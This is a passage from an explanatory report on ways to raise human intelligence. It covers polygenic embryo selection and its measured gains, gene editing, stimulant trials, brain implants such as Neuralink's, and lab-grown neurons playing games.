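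The best-known earlier estimates come from a 2014 article on embryo selection by Carl Shulman and Bostrom. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have an SD of 7.5 points. That is about the most that common variants could produce if they accounted for half of all variation in intelligence. With the Nucleus score, the SD is 4.6 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Expected maximum (SD) | Gain with the Nucleus score | Gain in Shulman and Bostrom's table |
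|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 | not listed |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

Choosing from more embryos brings diminishing returns. Going from ten to a hundred adds only 4.5 IQ points, and few couples produce even ten that are fit for transfer.

Better scores would also have a limited effect, because the gain grows with the square root of the variance explained. Nucleus says its score captures roughly 62% of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. A score that captured all of it would raise the gain from ten embryos to about 9 points. Whole-genome studies suggest that common and rare variants together explain 33–40% of the variation in cognitive ability, and a score that explained 40% of the variance between siblings would give about 10 points.

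In practice, couples would gain less than the formula suggests. Many transfers fail, and the couple then has to use the next-best embryo. If each transfer has an even chance of leading to a birth, the average gain falls from 7.1 points to 5.2 with ten embryos, and from 5.4 to 3.0 with five. Results also vary widely because the score leaves 81% of the variance between siblings unexplained. Even when the best of ten embryos leads to a birth, about one child in four would fall below the average the parents could have expected without selection.

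These estimates are much higher than those of a few years ago. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues calculated in the journal *Cell* that selecting the highest-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos to choose from and 3 with ten. The best genetic scores available then explained less than 5% of the variance in intelligence. Karavani's group also tested a genetic score for height in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families.

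### Whether the scores work between siblings

A polygenic score can predict well among unrelated people for reasons other than the effects of their own genes. Parents who carry favourable variants may also provide more books and better schools, and groups with different ancestry may differ in both genes and education. Comparing siblings removes most of this confounding, because they share parents and ancestry, and which variants each inherits is random. Embryo selection is also a choice among siblings, so its effectiveness depends on how well the score predicts differences between them.

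The most detailed published test comes from Herasight, another company that scores embryos. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a correlation of 0.406 between Herasight's score and a reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large research database, so the score accounts for 16.4% of the variance in test results. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, the effect was 0.355, so the score kept most of its predictive power within families.

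Researchers at King's College London found a much larger loss, using data on British twins whom the Twins Early Development Study had followed from age 7 to 26, according to the college's *What do polygenic scores really predict*. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* reports that about half the predictive power for intelligence and education came from differences between families. Scores for height and body mass index lost less. Part of the disagreement may arise because Herasight left data on years of schooling out of its scores. Those data predict less well between siblings than between strangers.

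The companies also adjust their results for the quality of the test. The Biobank's reasoning test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different scores. Its reliability, the correlation between the two attempts, is about 0.61. Random error in a test weakens its correlation with anything else, so statisticians estimate the correlation with the underlying ability as

*r*(ability) = *r*(test) / √reliability.

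For Herasight's score this gives 0.355 / √0.607 = 0.456, which raises the expected gain with ten embryos from 5.8 points to 7.4. The adjustment is valid if the errors are random, since genes affect a child's ability but not their luck on the day of the test. But it can't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing, and two minutes of verbal and numerical puzzles cover only part of what an IQ test does. Herasight partly addressed this by combining several tests, in British adults and in American children aged 9 and 10, and found a correlation of about 0.44 in both groups.

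Outsiders can't fully check this, because Herasight doesn't disclose how it built its score. Nucleus got similar results with its own score, but they don't count as independent confirmation because they came from about 40,000 siblings in the same Biobank, who took the same reasoning test. A stronger test would apply both scores to siblings from a different database who had taken a full IQ test.

### The advertising watchdog and the fertility doctors

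Nucleus sells its scores as part of a package called IVF+. The company says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. In September 2026, a week before the Vitruvian launch, the National Advertising Division, which reviews claims for the US advertising industry, recommended that Nucleus change its advertisements. The division found that the advertisements overstated the accuracy of predictions of disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour, and Nucleus planned to appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

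The division objected to the implication that the service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. Under the formula's own assumptions, with an *r* of 0.44, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have the highest IQ only about 26% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick. So the service can't reliably identify the smartest embryo even if the score is exactly as accurate as Nucleus says, though the claimed average gain of 7 points could still be true.

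The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for US fertility doctors, went further in December 2025. Its committees called polygenic embryo screening "nascent and unproven" and concluded, as Freedom Bunker reports, that clinics should not use it yet. A direct test of the IQ claims will take years, because Nucleus began scoring embryos only in 2025 and the children are too young for a meaningful IQ test. A proper trial would also have to compare them with children from embryos chosen without the score.

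### Ancestry and unwanted side effects

Scores work best for people whose ancestry resembles that of the people in the original data, who were mostly European. Variants in a score are often markers for a nearby variant that causes the effect, and the two don't always occur together in other populations. In Herasight's American sample, the score kept 66% of its strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans. At those ratios, the 7-point gain would shrink to about 4.7 and 4.2 points. The East Asian figure is uncertain because it comes from only 136 children.

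Variants that affect intelligence can also affect other traits, so selecting for intelligence may change those too. Earlier genetic studies had linked variants for higher ability to autism and anorexia. Herasight checked 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favourable links, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and no increase in autistic traits. Because this comparison was between unrelated children, some of the links may reflect family background. In comparisons between siblings, those with higher scores had lower rates of high blood pressure and showed no clear difference in happiness.

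The practical benefits to a child would be modest. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 population SDs. Based on Herasight's sibling results, that increase predicts 0.17 SD more education and 0.11 SD more family income. But if a whole generation came from best-of-ten selection with the Nucleus score, people with IQs above 160 would be about four times as common as today. That could matter to a society, but it would require a very large number of couples to use IVF.

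### Selecting many times over

Choosing one embryo uses only the variation between a few siblings. Shulman and Bostrom described a way to repeat the choice without waiting for anyone to grow up, which they called iterated embryo selection:

1. Score a batch of embryos and pick the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make a new batch of embryos.
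4. Repeat until the genetic change is large enough, then transfer an embryo.

Each round might take six months or less, compared with more than twenty years for a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add less than 65 IQ points over five rounds and less than 130 over ten. They gave upper limits because the embryos would become more alike with each round, leaving less variation to select from.

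The proposal's most committed advocate is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote such methods. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) set a goal of creating many people 7 SDs above the mean in intelligence. He believes nobody alive can solve the problems of building machine intelligence safely. He warned that the figures in his summary table were made up, but he gave a calculation for genetic methods, in which repeated selection raises a polygenic score by 10 SDs. If the score explains at least a ninth of the variance in intelligence, its correlation with intelligence is at least √(1/9), or a third, so intelligence would rise by at least 3.3 SDs, or 50 IQ points.

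That is less than half his goal. At an accuracy of a third, average parents would need 21 SDs of selection to have a child at +7 SD, and at the accuracy Nucleus claims they would need 16. There are enough variants for this. If 10,000 of them contribute equally and each is present in half of all chromosomes, a genome with every favourable version would score about 140 SDs above the mean. But the weights may not hold that far out, because geneticists estimate them from people within a few SDs of the average, and nobody has ever had a score 10 SDs above it. Repeated shuffling would also separate many markers from the variants that affect intelligence.

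Benson-Tilsen favours a variant that would use cells in a dish and need no embryos until the end. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, shuffles a cell's two sets of chromosomes and gives each new cell one set. If technicians could trigger meiosis in cells that then kept growing, they could score many of them, fuse the best pairs and start again. He estimated that this could provide over 10 standard deviations of selection within a few months for very roughly $100,000, but nobody had developed the necessary step when he wrote.

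Chromosome selection would achieve less, but in a single round. A person has two copies of each of 23 chromosomes, and ordinary reproduction passes on a random mixture of them. If technicians could take the better copy of each chromosome from each parent, and all chromosomes mattered equally, the child's score would be about 3.8 SDs above the couple's average. At the accuracy Nucleus claims, that is about 25 IQ points. The obstacle is moving whole chromosomes between cells without breaking or losing any.

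### The epigenetic obstacle

All the cell-based methods face the same difficulty. DNA carries chemical marks that help determine which genes are active. These marks and the proteins that package the DNA make up a cell's epigenetic state. Eggs and sperm acquire a special pattern of marks as they form. For about a hundred human genes, the marks switch off either the mother's copy or the father's, and an embryo needs exactly one active copy of each. When the pattern is wrong, children can have severe growth or learning disorders.

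A cell that has spent months in a dish doesn't have the right epigenetic pattern, even if its DNA sequence is perfect. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. He says researchers don't fully understand which epigenetic state leads to healthy development and don't know how to produce it reliably. Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs made from stem cells, so the problem can be solved in mammals. But most of those mouse embryos failed, and a failure rate that is acceptable in mice would not be acceptable in children.

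He suggests avoiding the problem by taking chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised embryos, which already have the right marks. But reading a sperm's DNA destroys the sperm.

### Editing embryos

Gene editing could in principle add favourable variants that neither parent has. The usual tool, CRISPR, uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting protein to a matching stretch of DNA. The cell then repairs the cut and may change the sequence. Newer base editors change a single letter of the code without cutting through both strands.

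Intelligence is hard to raise by gene editing because each variant has a very small effect. If 10,000 common variants equally share 30% of the variance in IQ, adding one favourable copy of one of them raises IQ by about 0.1 points, so gaining 15 points would take about 130 correct edits. An editor would also need to know which variants affect intelligence, because changing a marker that is merely inherited with one of them would have no effect. Embryo selection avoids this problem because the marker and the nearby causal variant usually pass to the embryo together.

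Every edit also carries a risk of damage. The guide can match the wrong place in the genome, and even a cut in the right place can cause damage. Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) cut a gene on chromosome 6 in human embryos and found that about half of the breaks went unrepaired, which often led the cells to lose part or all of the chromosome. Editing an embryo directly can also change only some of its cells. It would be safer to edit stem cells in a dish, check their DNA and use only the undamaged ones, but making a baby from those cells brings back the epigenetic problem.

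Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would involve such pregnancies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

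### Editing adult brains

Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up and the problem that a future child can't consent. But the editing machinery would have to reach tens of billions of neurons. Doctors usually deliver genes with harmless viruses, which have room for only small amounts of DNA and can provoke an immune reaction that prevents a second dose. Few of these viruses cross from the blood into the brain. The editing machinery also sometimes damages DNA, and the adult brain rarely replaces neurons.

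The benefit would also be smaller than from editing an embryo. Many of the relevant genes are active only while the brain is growing. Adults are also past the childhood periods when the brain learns most easily, and the edits would miss some cells. Benson-Tilsen puts an "optimistic ceiling" on adult editing at 2 or 3 SDs, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That ceiling is a guess, and the true effect could be close to zero, because nobody has measured the effect of introducing even one of these variants into an adult brain.

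### What stimulants do for healthy adults

Researchers have tested drugs for enhancement in randomised trials, but not any of the genetic methods. The most studied drugs are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, which treat ADHD, and modafinil, which treats narcolepsy. The two ADHD drugs raise levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that neurons use to adjust attention and motivation. Modafinil also raises dopamine, but by less.

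Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 studies in which healthy adults took a single dose:

| Drug | Overall effect (SD) | Largest effect on one ability (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | 0.43, on recall |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | 0.28, on updating memory |
| Dextroamphetamine | none found | none found |

On the IQ scale, 0.21 SD would be about 3 points. But the tests mostly measured attention, memory and self-control rather than reasoning, and the effect wears off within hours. An earlier analysis by Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015) of 48 studies found stimulant effects of similar size, from 0.13 SD for working memory to 0.45 SD for remembering material after a delay.

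These drugs may not help with hard problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people knapsack puzzles, in which the player chooses the most valuable set of objects that stays under a weight limit. On methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or modafinil, they spent more time and tried more moves than on a placebo, but they were no more likely to find the best solution, and the quality of their moves fell. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. In a chess trial by Franke and colleagues (2017), players on modafinil or methylphenidate took longer over their games and lost more of them by running out of time. They did better than on a placebo only when the analysis adjusted for the extra time.

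Supplements have done no better. Creatine helps cells store energy, but when Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) gave it to 123 people for six weeks, they estimated a benefit of about 1 IQ point on a test of abstract reasoning, too small to distinguish from zero.

Benson-Tilsen rejects such drugs as too weak for his purposes, but suggests a more ambitious kind, a signalling molecule that switches on whole networks of genes, as hormones do. It might give an adult back a child's capacity for learning. He had not looked into the idea enough to know whether it made sense, and he notes that the adult brain may have permanently lost some of the connections it would need.

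### Algernon's law

Evolution has had a long time to produce any simple change that would make people more intelligent. Supporters and critics of enhancement call this objection Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's 1959 story whose artificially raised intelligence soon collapses. In Benson-Tilsen's careful version, any change to the brain that evolution could have made but did not would not, on balance, have increased the number of surviving descendants. If intelligence helps people leave descendants, then a change that raises it must either be one that evolution could not have made or have a drawback.

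Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig (2011) described the possible drawbacks of enhancement. Many mental abilities work best at a middling level, so someone already near the optimum can only lose from having more. For example, too little focus makes a person distractible, and too much makes it hard to notice anything unexpected. Improving one ability can also harm another. The Russian memory performer Solomon Shereshevsky could recall long lists for years but had trouble grasping the general meaning of a text. Besides the conduction delays in a larger brain, a larger head makes birth more dangerous. Bowman's knapsack experiment fits this account, since the drugs did the most harm to people who were already good at the puzzles.

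Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2009) accepted the objection as a useful first test and identified three kinds of case in which an enhancement could pass it.

Conditions may have changed since the brain evolved. A brain that used more energy was dangerous when food was scarce, but a rich society can easily feed it. Benson-Tilsen adds that modern people have materials that were never available to evolution, such as metal wires.

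Evolution also selects against traits that reduce the number of descendants, even if those traits are good for the person or for society. Kong and colleagues (2017) studied about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 and found that genetic variants associated with more education had become slightly rarer, because people who carried them had fewer children.

The third exception is that evolution can't make every useful change. It can't reach a new design when every intermediate step is worse, and it doesn't reliably spread variants with very small advantages. In a population of *N* breeding individuals, chance outweighs selection when a variant changes the number of descendants by a proportion smaller than about 1/(2*N*). For the roughly 10,000 breeding individuals that geneticists usually assume for most of human history, that is 0.005%. Selection would therefore outweigh chance for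 a variant that adds 0.1 IQ points only if each extra point raised the number of descendants by more than 0.05%. New mutations also keep appearing, most of them slightly harmful, and selection never removes them all. As a result, everyone carries many variants that slightly lower ability and bring no benefit.

Embryo selection can use this third exception, so Algernon's law is a weak objection to a gain of 7 points. The selected child also stays well within the range of people already alive, and Herasight's checks found no large hidden drawback. The objection is stronger against drugs, which push a working system away from its usual balance, and against gains of 5 or 7 SDs, for which nobody has any data.

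The closest evidence on such large changes comes from farm animals. At eight weeks old, meat chickens of a 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms, while those of a 2005 strain weighed 4.2 kilograms on the same feed. Breeders had therefore moved a trait affected by many genes, each with a small effect, far beyond its old range, much as iterated selection would. Modern meat chickens are also prone to heart failure and lameness.

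## Combining living neurons with electronics

Surgeons can implant electronics in an adult brain, which avoids embryo selection's wait for a child to grow up. People with paralysis already use implants to type and control computers. Engineers can also grow living neurons on a chip, and laboratories can buy a $35,000 machine that runs on human neurons. So far, there is little evidence that either approach leads to greater-than-human intelligence.

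### How an implant reads and writes

An electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron can pick up its spikes. Software counts the spikes at each electrode every 10 or 20 milliseconds, and a decoder turns the counts into a command. In the simplest decoders, the velocity of a cursor is a weighted sum of the firing rates:

*v* = Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ + *b*,

where *f*ᵢ is the rate at electrode *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight and *b* is a constant. To find the weights, the user tries to move a hand towards targets on a screen while the software records which electrodes respond to which direction.

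Speech requires a more complex decoder. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which English speech sound he is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

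He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words per minute, about a third of normal speaking speed. The system got 53% of his sentences exactly right at the first attempt and another 26% mostly right. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, it got more than 99% of the words right. He found mouthing the words less tiring than trying to voice them, and his speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50.

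Stimulating neurons is less precise than recording from them. An electrode passes a small current that makes nearby neurons fire together, including some whose axons only pass by, and it can't activate one type of cell without affecting its neighbours. Even so, when Flesher and colleagues (2021) stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's cortex whenever his robotic hand made contact with an object, his median time for a grasping task fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. Light can be more selective, but researchers must first alter the chosen neurons by giving them a gene for a light-sensitive channel.

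### Electrodes, patients and bits per second

The standard test of cursor control is a grid of squares, one of which lights up as the target. The score is

log₂ *N* × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / time,

where *N* is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares each correct click is worth 9.8 bits, so a user who makes one a second without mistakes scores 9.8 bits per second.

Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced in October 2026 that an implant user had set a record of 11.32 bits per second. In 2017 the best of three patients in a Stanford University study scored 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The new record is above the company's figure for able-bodied people using a mouse, which Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports as 8 to 10 bits per second.

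| System | Electrodes | Position | Best reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | Flexible threads in the cortex | 11.32 bits/s |
| Card and colleagues | 256 | Four arrays in the speech area | 2.90 bits/s by cursor, 56 words per minute by speech |
| Paradromics Connexus | 421 | 1.5 mm into the cortex | Over 200 bits/s in sheep |
| Synchron Stentrode | 16 | Inside a blood vessel in the brain | 1–2 bits/s, by Paradromics' comparison |

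Paradromics, a Texan rival of Neuralink, obtained its figure differently. According to its *Think Fast*, the company played sequences of tones to sheep and identified the tones from activity in the auditory cortex. The score measures how much the device can read about a sound the experimenters chose. It doesn't show that a sheep or a person could produce 200 bits of intended output per second. Fromson's *University of Michigan implants first-in-human Paradromics wireless brain-computer interface* reports that surgeons at the university put the first long-term Connexus into a patient in 2026. The Next Web's *Neuralink finally has a real rival* noted at the time that nobody had yet seen it work in that patient.

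Doctors thread the Stentrode in through a vein, which avoids open brain surgery, but it records from farther away. *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode* describes two men with ALS, aged 67 and 73, who could not speak or move their limbs but could still use an eye tracker. An implant is worth having for such patients only if it works better than the eye tracker.

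Neuralink has more patients than any other company that puts electrodes into the cortex. It had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its pivotal trial, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). A pivotal trial can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant remains experimental and doesn't restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

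Most of Neuralink's performance figures come from the company. Outside sources mainly confirm who has had the surgery. For example, UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* confirms seven operations at a London hospital in late 2025. The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review* reports that the company has submitted results from its first three patients to the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

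Durability has improved since the first operations. Threads pulled out of the first patient's cortex, leaving only 10–15% of the electrodes working, compared with 39% in the second patient. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants after changes to the procedure. Decoders also need recalibration because the recorded activity drifts from day to day. Neuralink says that training on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings kept its decoders working for weeks without it.

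### Reading through the skull

A device that needed no surgery would suit healthy people better, but the skull and scalp blur together the electrical signals from millions of neurons. In 2025 researchers at Meta reconstructed what 35 volunteers were typing from recordings made outside the head. They got 32% of the characters wrong on average with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 67% wrong with electrodes on the scalp. The magnetic scanner weighs about half a tonne and needs a shielded room, and the researchers were decoding text that the volunteers were already typing on a keyboard.

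Merge Labs, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised about $250 million in January 2026. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information with ultrasound, which penetrates deep into tissue. Ordinary ultrasound imaging of the brain detects changes in blood flow, which lag neural activity by a second or more. To reduce this delay, the molecules would have to signal neural activity directly. Delivering them to human neurons would raise many of the same problems as editing the genes of an adult brain. Merge Labs described this as long-term research and had no human results to show when it announced the funding.

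### Evidence from people with nothing to restore

An implant that lets a paralysed man communicate at 56 words per minute changes his life, but a healthy person can already speak almost three times as fast. Success in restoring a lost output is therefore weak evidence that an implant could make a healthy person think better.

The nearest evidence comes from patients with epilepsy, who sometimes have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded the patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories, when eight patients remembered something successfully. Playing similar patterns back into the hippocampus improved their short-term recall by 37%. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated the temporal lobe of 25 patients only when a decoder predicted that they would forget a word, and recall rose by 15%. But Jacobs and colleagues (2016)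 found that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring area made memory worse in a group of 49 patients. The location and timing of the pulses therefore matter. Because epilepsy often impairs memory, the stimulation that helped may have repaired a deficit rather than improved healthy memory.

In healthy people, researchers have mostly tried passing weak electric currents through the scalp. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled single-session experiments with direct current and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined. Grover and colleagues (2022) had better results with alternating current tuned to the brain's own rhythms. After 20 minutes of stimulation a day for four days, people aged 65 to 88 remembered lists of words better for at least a month. The result is promising, but remembering more words doesn't show that people can solve harder problems, and older adults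 may be regaining memory they had lost with age.

### Would more bandwidth help?

Musk has long argued that people communicate too slowly with their machines. In 2024 he forecast rates of 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Two years later, the record was 11.32 bits per second.

Bostrom doubted that faster input to the brain would help, mainly because the retina already sends it nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex specialises in making sense of them. An implant would also have to provide its data in a form the brain could use. He thought a computer outside the body could provide most of an implant's benefits.

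Zheng and Meister's estimate of about 10 bits per second strengthens the argument on the output side, because it places the limit on deliberate output inside the brain. If they are right, the best implants can barely improve as a way of expressing decisions. Faster output would also save less time than it seems. If a programmer spends a tenth of the day typing and clicking and the rest reading and thinking, then by Amdahl's law an infinitely fast implant would make the whole job only 11% faster.

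Supporters of implants can answer that nobody has recorded more than a tiny sample of the brain. In a January 2026 preprint, *The curse of dimensionality in motor cortex*, Neuralink's researchers found that estimates of the number of independent patterns in the motor cortex kept rising as they recorded more neurons. Extra electrodes would therefore pick up extra signals. Many of those signals may be involved in unconscious fine muscle control, so recording them could make a robotic arm move more gracefully without helping its owner think.

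### A million connections

Benson-Tilsen agrees with Bostrom about links to computers. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* he dismisses ordinary interfaces as "weaksauce" because nobody knows how to write code that transforms neural signals in ways useful to a mind. His more interesting idea is to leave out the code and connect neurons to other neurons. Wired electrodes would read activity in one region and write it into another, and the neurons at both ends would learn to use the link as they do natural ones.

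He bases the idea on the brain's wiring. White matter, the bundles of long insulated axons, fills about a tenth of a rodent's brain but half of a human one. It uses so much space and energy that fast long-range communication must be valuable, and metal or optical fibre could carry signals faster in less room. In the earlier example, where a neuron takes 10 milliseconds to respond and a signal takes 15 to cross the brain, an instant link would raise the rate from 40 steps per second to 100. Present devices are too slow for this. The Connexus takes 11 milliseconds to read and decode its signals, which would use up most of the 15 saved, though a link that only relayed spikes could skip the decoding.

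The main obstacle is the number of connections. Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect would need more than a million, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Stevenson and Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, going from 1,024 electrodes to a million would take over 70 years. Neuralink hopes to go faster, and in 2025 it planned implants with more than 25,000 electrodes by 2028, about one-fortieth of a million. At 16 electrodes per thread, a million electrodes would need 62,500 threads. Inserting them would take 26 hours at the 1.5 seconds per thread that the company gave for its newer robot.

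Benson-Tilsen also warns that electrodes kill more neurons than they record. The total loss may be tolerable, since a million electrodes that each killed ten neurons would destroy about as many as the cortex loses to ageing in four months, by Pakkenberg and Gundersen's (1997) estimate of 85,000 a day. But the losses would cluster in the few regions with implants, and each insertion could tear a blood vessel. He also worries that a wire between electrodes would lack the backward signals that natural synapses carry, which may be important for learning.

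Split-brain surgery offers a test of how much long-range links matter to intelligence. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million axons that joins the two halves of the brain. Patients then have trouble combining what the two halves see and feel, but their verbal IQ usually stays about the same. If losing 200 million connections barely changes test scores, adding a million may not help much. The comparison isn't quite fair to Benson-Tilsen, because the halves had already spent years learning together, and he is interested in kinds of creative problem-solving that an IQ test may miss.

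### Linking brains and adding tissue

Benson-Tilsen thinks that linking two people's brains might need perhaps a hundredth as many connections, because each brain would contribute its own abilities. Such a link could in principle carry hunches that a person can't put into words. He isn't sure that two linked people would be much better at philosophical problems than two people talking.

Experiments connecting human brains have so far sent information far more slowly than speech. Jiang and colleagues (2019) connected groups of three people to play a simplified Tetris. Two of them could see where a falling block had to go, and scalp electrodes read whether they wanted to rotate it. A magnetic pulse then made the third person, who couldn't see the bottom of the screen, perceive a flash of light for "yes". The five groups made the right choice 81% of the time. Each message carried at most one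 bit and took several seconds, while speech carries about 39 bits per second.

Another possibility is to give the brain more neurons. Benson-Tilsen suggests transplanting more than 100 million, or connecting a brain to neurons in a vat. In trials for Parkinson's disease, Tabar and colleagues (2025) gave patients up to 5.4 million cells, nearly 20 times fewer, to replace one missing type of neuron. Revah and colleagues (2022) transplanted clumps of human cortical tissue into newborn rats. The tissue grew, connected to the rats' brains and responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers.

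Han and colleagues (2013) made healthy mice learn faster by giving them human glial progenitors, which develop into the brain's support cells. These mice did better than others at mazes and at remembering where objects were. The experiment shows that added cells can improve a normal brain, at least when they come from a more capable species. It offers no obvious treatment for people, who already have human glia.

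Transplanted neurons could also replace electrodes that are pushed into brain tissue, and might allow two-way signalling. In November 2026 Neuralink received a US patent on a brain interface in which surgeons would lay neurons on the surface of the cortex (Inside BCI, *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface*, 2026). The neurons would grow into the brain and form synapses there, while a camera or electrodes above them would record their activity and light would stimulate them. Two of the inventors, Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, had left Neuralink to found Science Corporation, which reported in 2024 that five of nine mice with a similar implant learned to respond to its signals. Neither company has tried the method in people.

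### Pong in a dish

The other kind of hybrid uses lab-grown neurons instead of a person. Technicians turn human blood or skin cells into stem cells, turn those into neurons, and grow them on an array of electrodes. The electrodes deliver pulses that represent a situation, the neurons respond, and software converts their spikes into an action. The result of the action determines the next pulses.

Kagan and colleagues (2022), most of them from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, used such a loop to play the video game Pong. Their system, DishBrain, held about 800,000 human or mouse neurons. Eight electrodes sent pulses to the culture. The location of the pulses encoded the ball's height, and their frequency encoded its distance. The paddle moved up or down depending on which of two other areas of the culture was more active.

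Reward was harder to arrange because cultured neurons have no appetite. The researchers relied on a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author, that neurons act to make their inputs more predictable. When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular burst of pulses. After a miss, it received four seconds of pulses at random times and places.

Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers compared the first five minutes with the last fifteen. Both human and mouse cultures had longer rallies in the later period. Controls without cells didn't improve, nor did cultures that moved the paddle without any information about the ball. Cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback after hits and misses didn't show the same learning. But the effect was small, and rallies still averaged fewer than two hits. The cultures also seemed to start afresh in every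 session instead of retaining what they had learned on previous days. Cortical Labs nevertheless advertises that its neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong" and need minimal training data to "master complex tasks".

The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", by which Kagan's group meant that the cells responded to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Balci and about 30 colleagues (2023) objected that most people understand the word to mean a capacity for feeling, for which the experiment gave no evidence, and that many simple systems would meet the group's broad definition. Kagan's group defended its definition and called for agreed terms. The dispute was mainly about words, since both sides accepted that the cultures' activity had changed.

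### Commercial machines and what they have done

Cortical Labs began selling a smaller machine, the CL1, in 2025. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) describes a box with 59 electrodes and a built-in life-support system that keeps the cells alive for up to six months. About 40 laboratories, companies and individuals own a CL1 or pay for remote access, according to company figures reported in Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*.

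Users have connected CL1s to the shooting game Doom and the racing game Mario Kart. It is hard to tell how much the neurons do in these demonstrations, because ordinary software prepares their input and interprets their output. In the Mario Kart work, Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln used reservoir computing. The living network turns each input into a complicated pattern of spikes, and the researchers train only a layer of conventional software to read the pattern. This cut training from several days to a few minutes by moving the learning from the neurons to the software. The group's September 2026 preprint shows that the cultures, like electronic reservoirs, can combine inputs nonlinearly and briefly retain them, which a reservoir needs to do.

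Several groups use organoids, small balls of neural tissue that grow in three dimensions:

- Cai and colleagues (2023) used one as a reservoir to tell eight speakers apart by the way they pronounced Japanese vowels. Accuracy rose from 51% to 78% with training.
- The Swiss company FinalSpark rents remote access to 16 organoids of roughly 10,000 neurons, with eight electrodes each. Fred Jordan and colleagues (2024) reported that the organoids lived for up to 100 days.
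- Robbins and colleagues (2026) had mouse organoids balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. When an algorithm chose the training pulses according to past results, the organoids reached a set standard in 46% of training cycles, compared with about 4% when the pulses were random and 2% with none.

The last experiment is the best evidence of learning in the tissue itself, because the random pulses show that stimulation alone isn't enough. But the organoids lost the skill after a 45-minute break. Balasubramaniam's group says that its CL1 cultures still played Mario Kart after training on other tasks, but it hasn't yet published that result.

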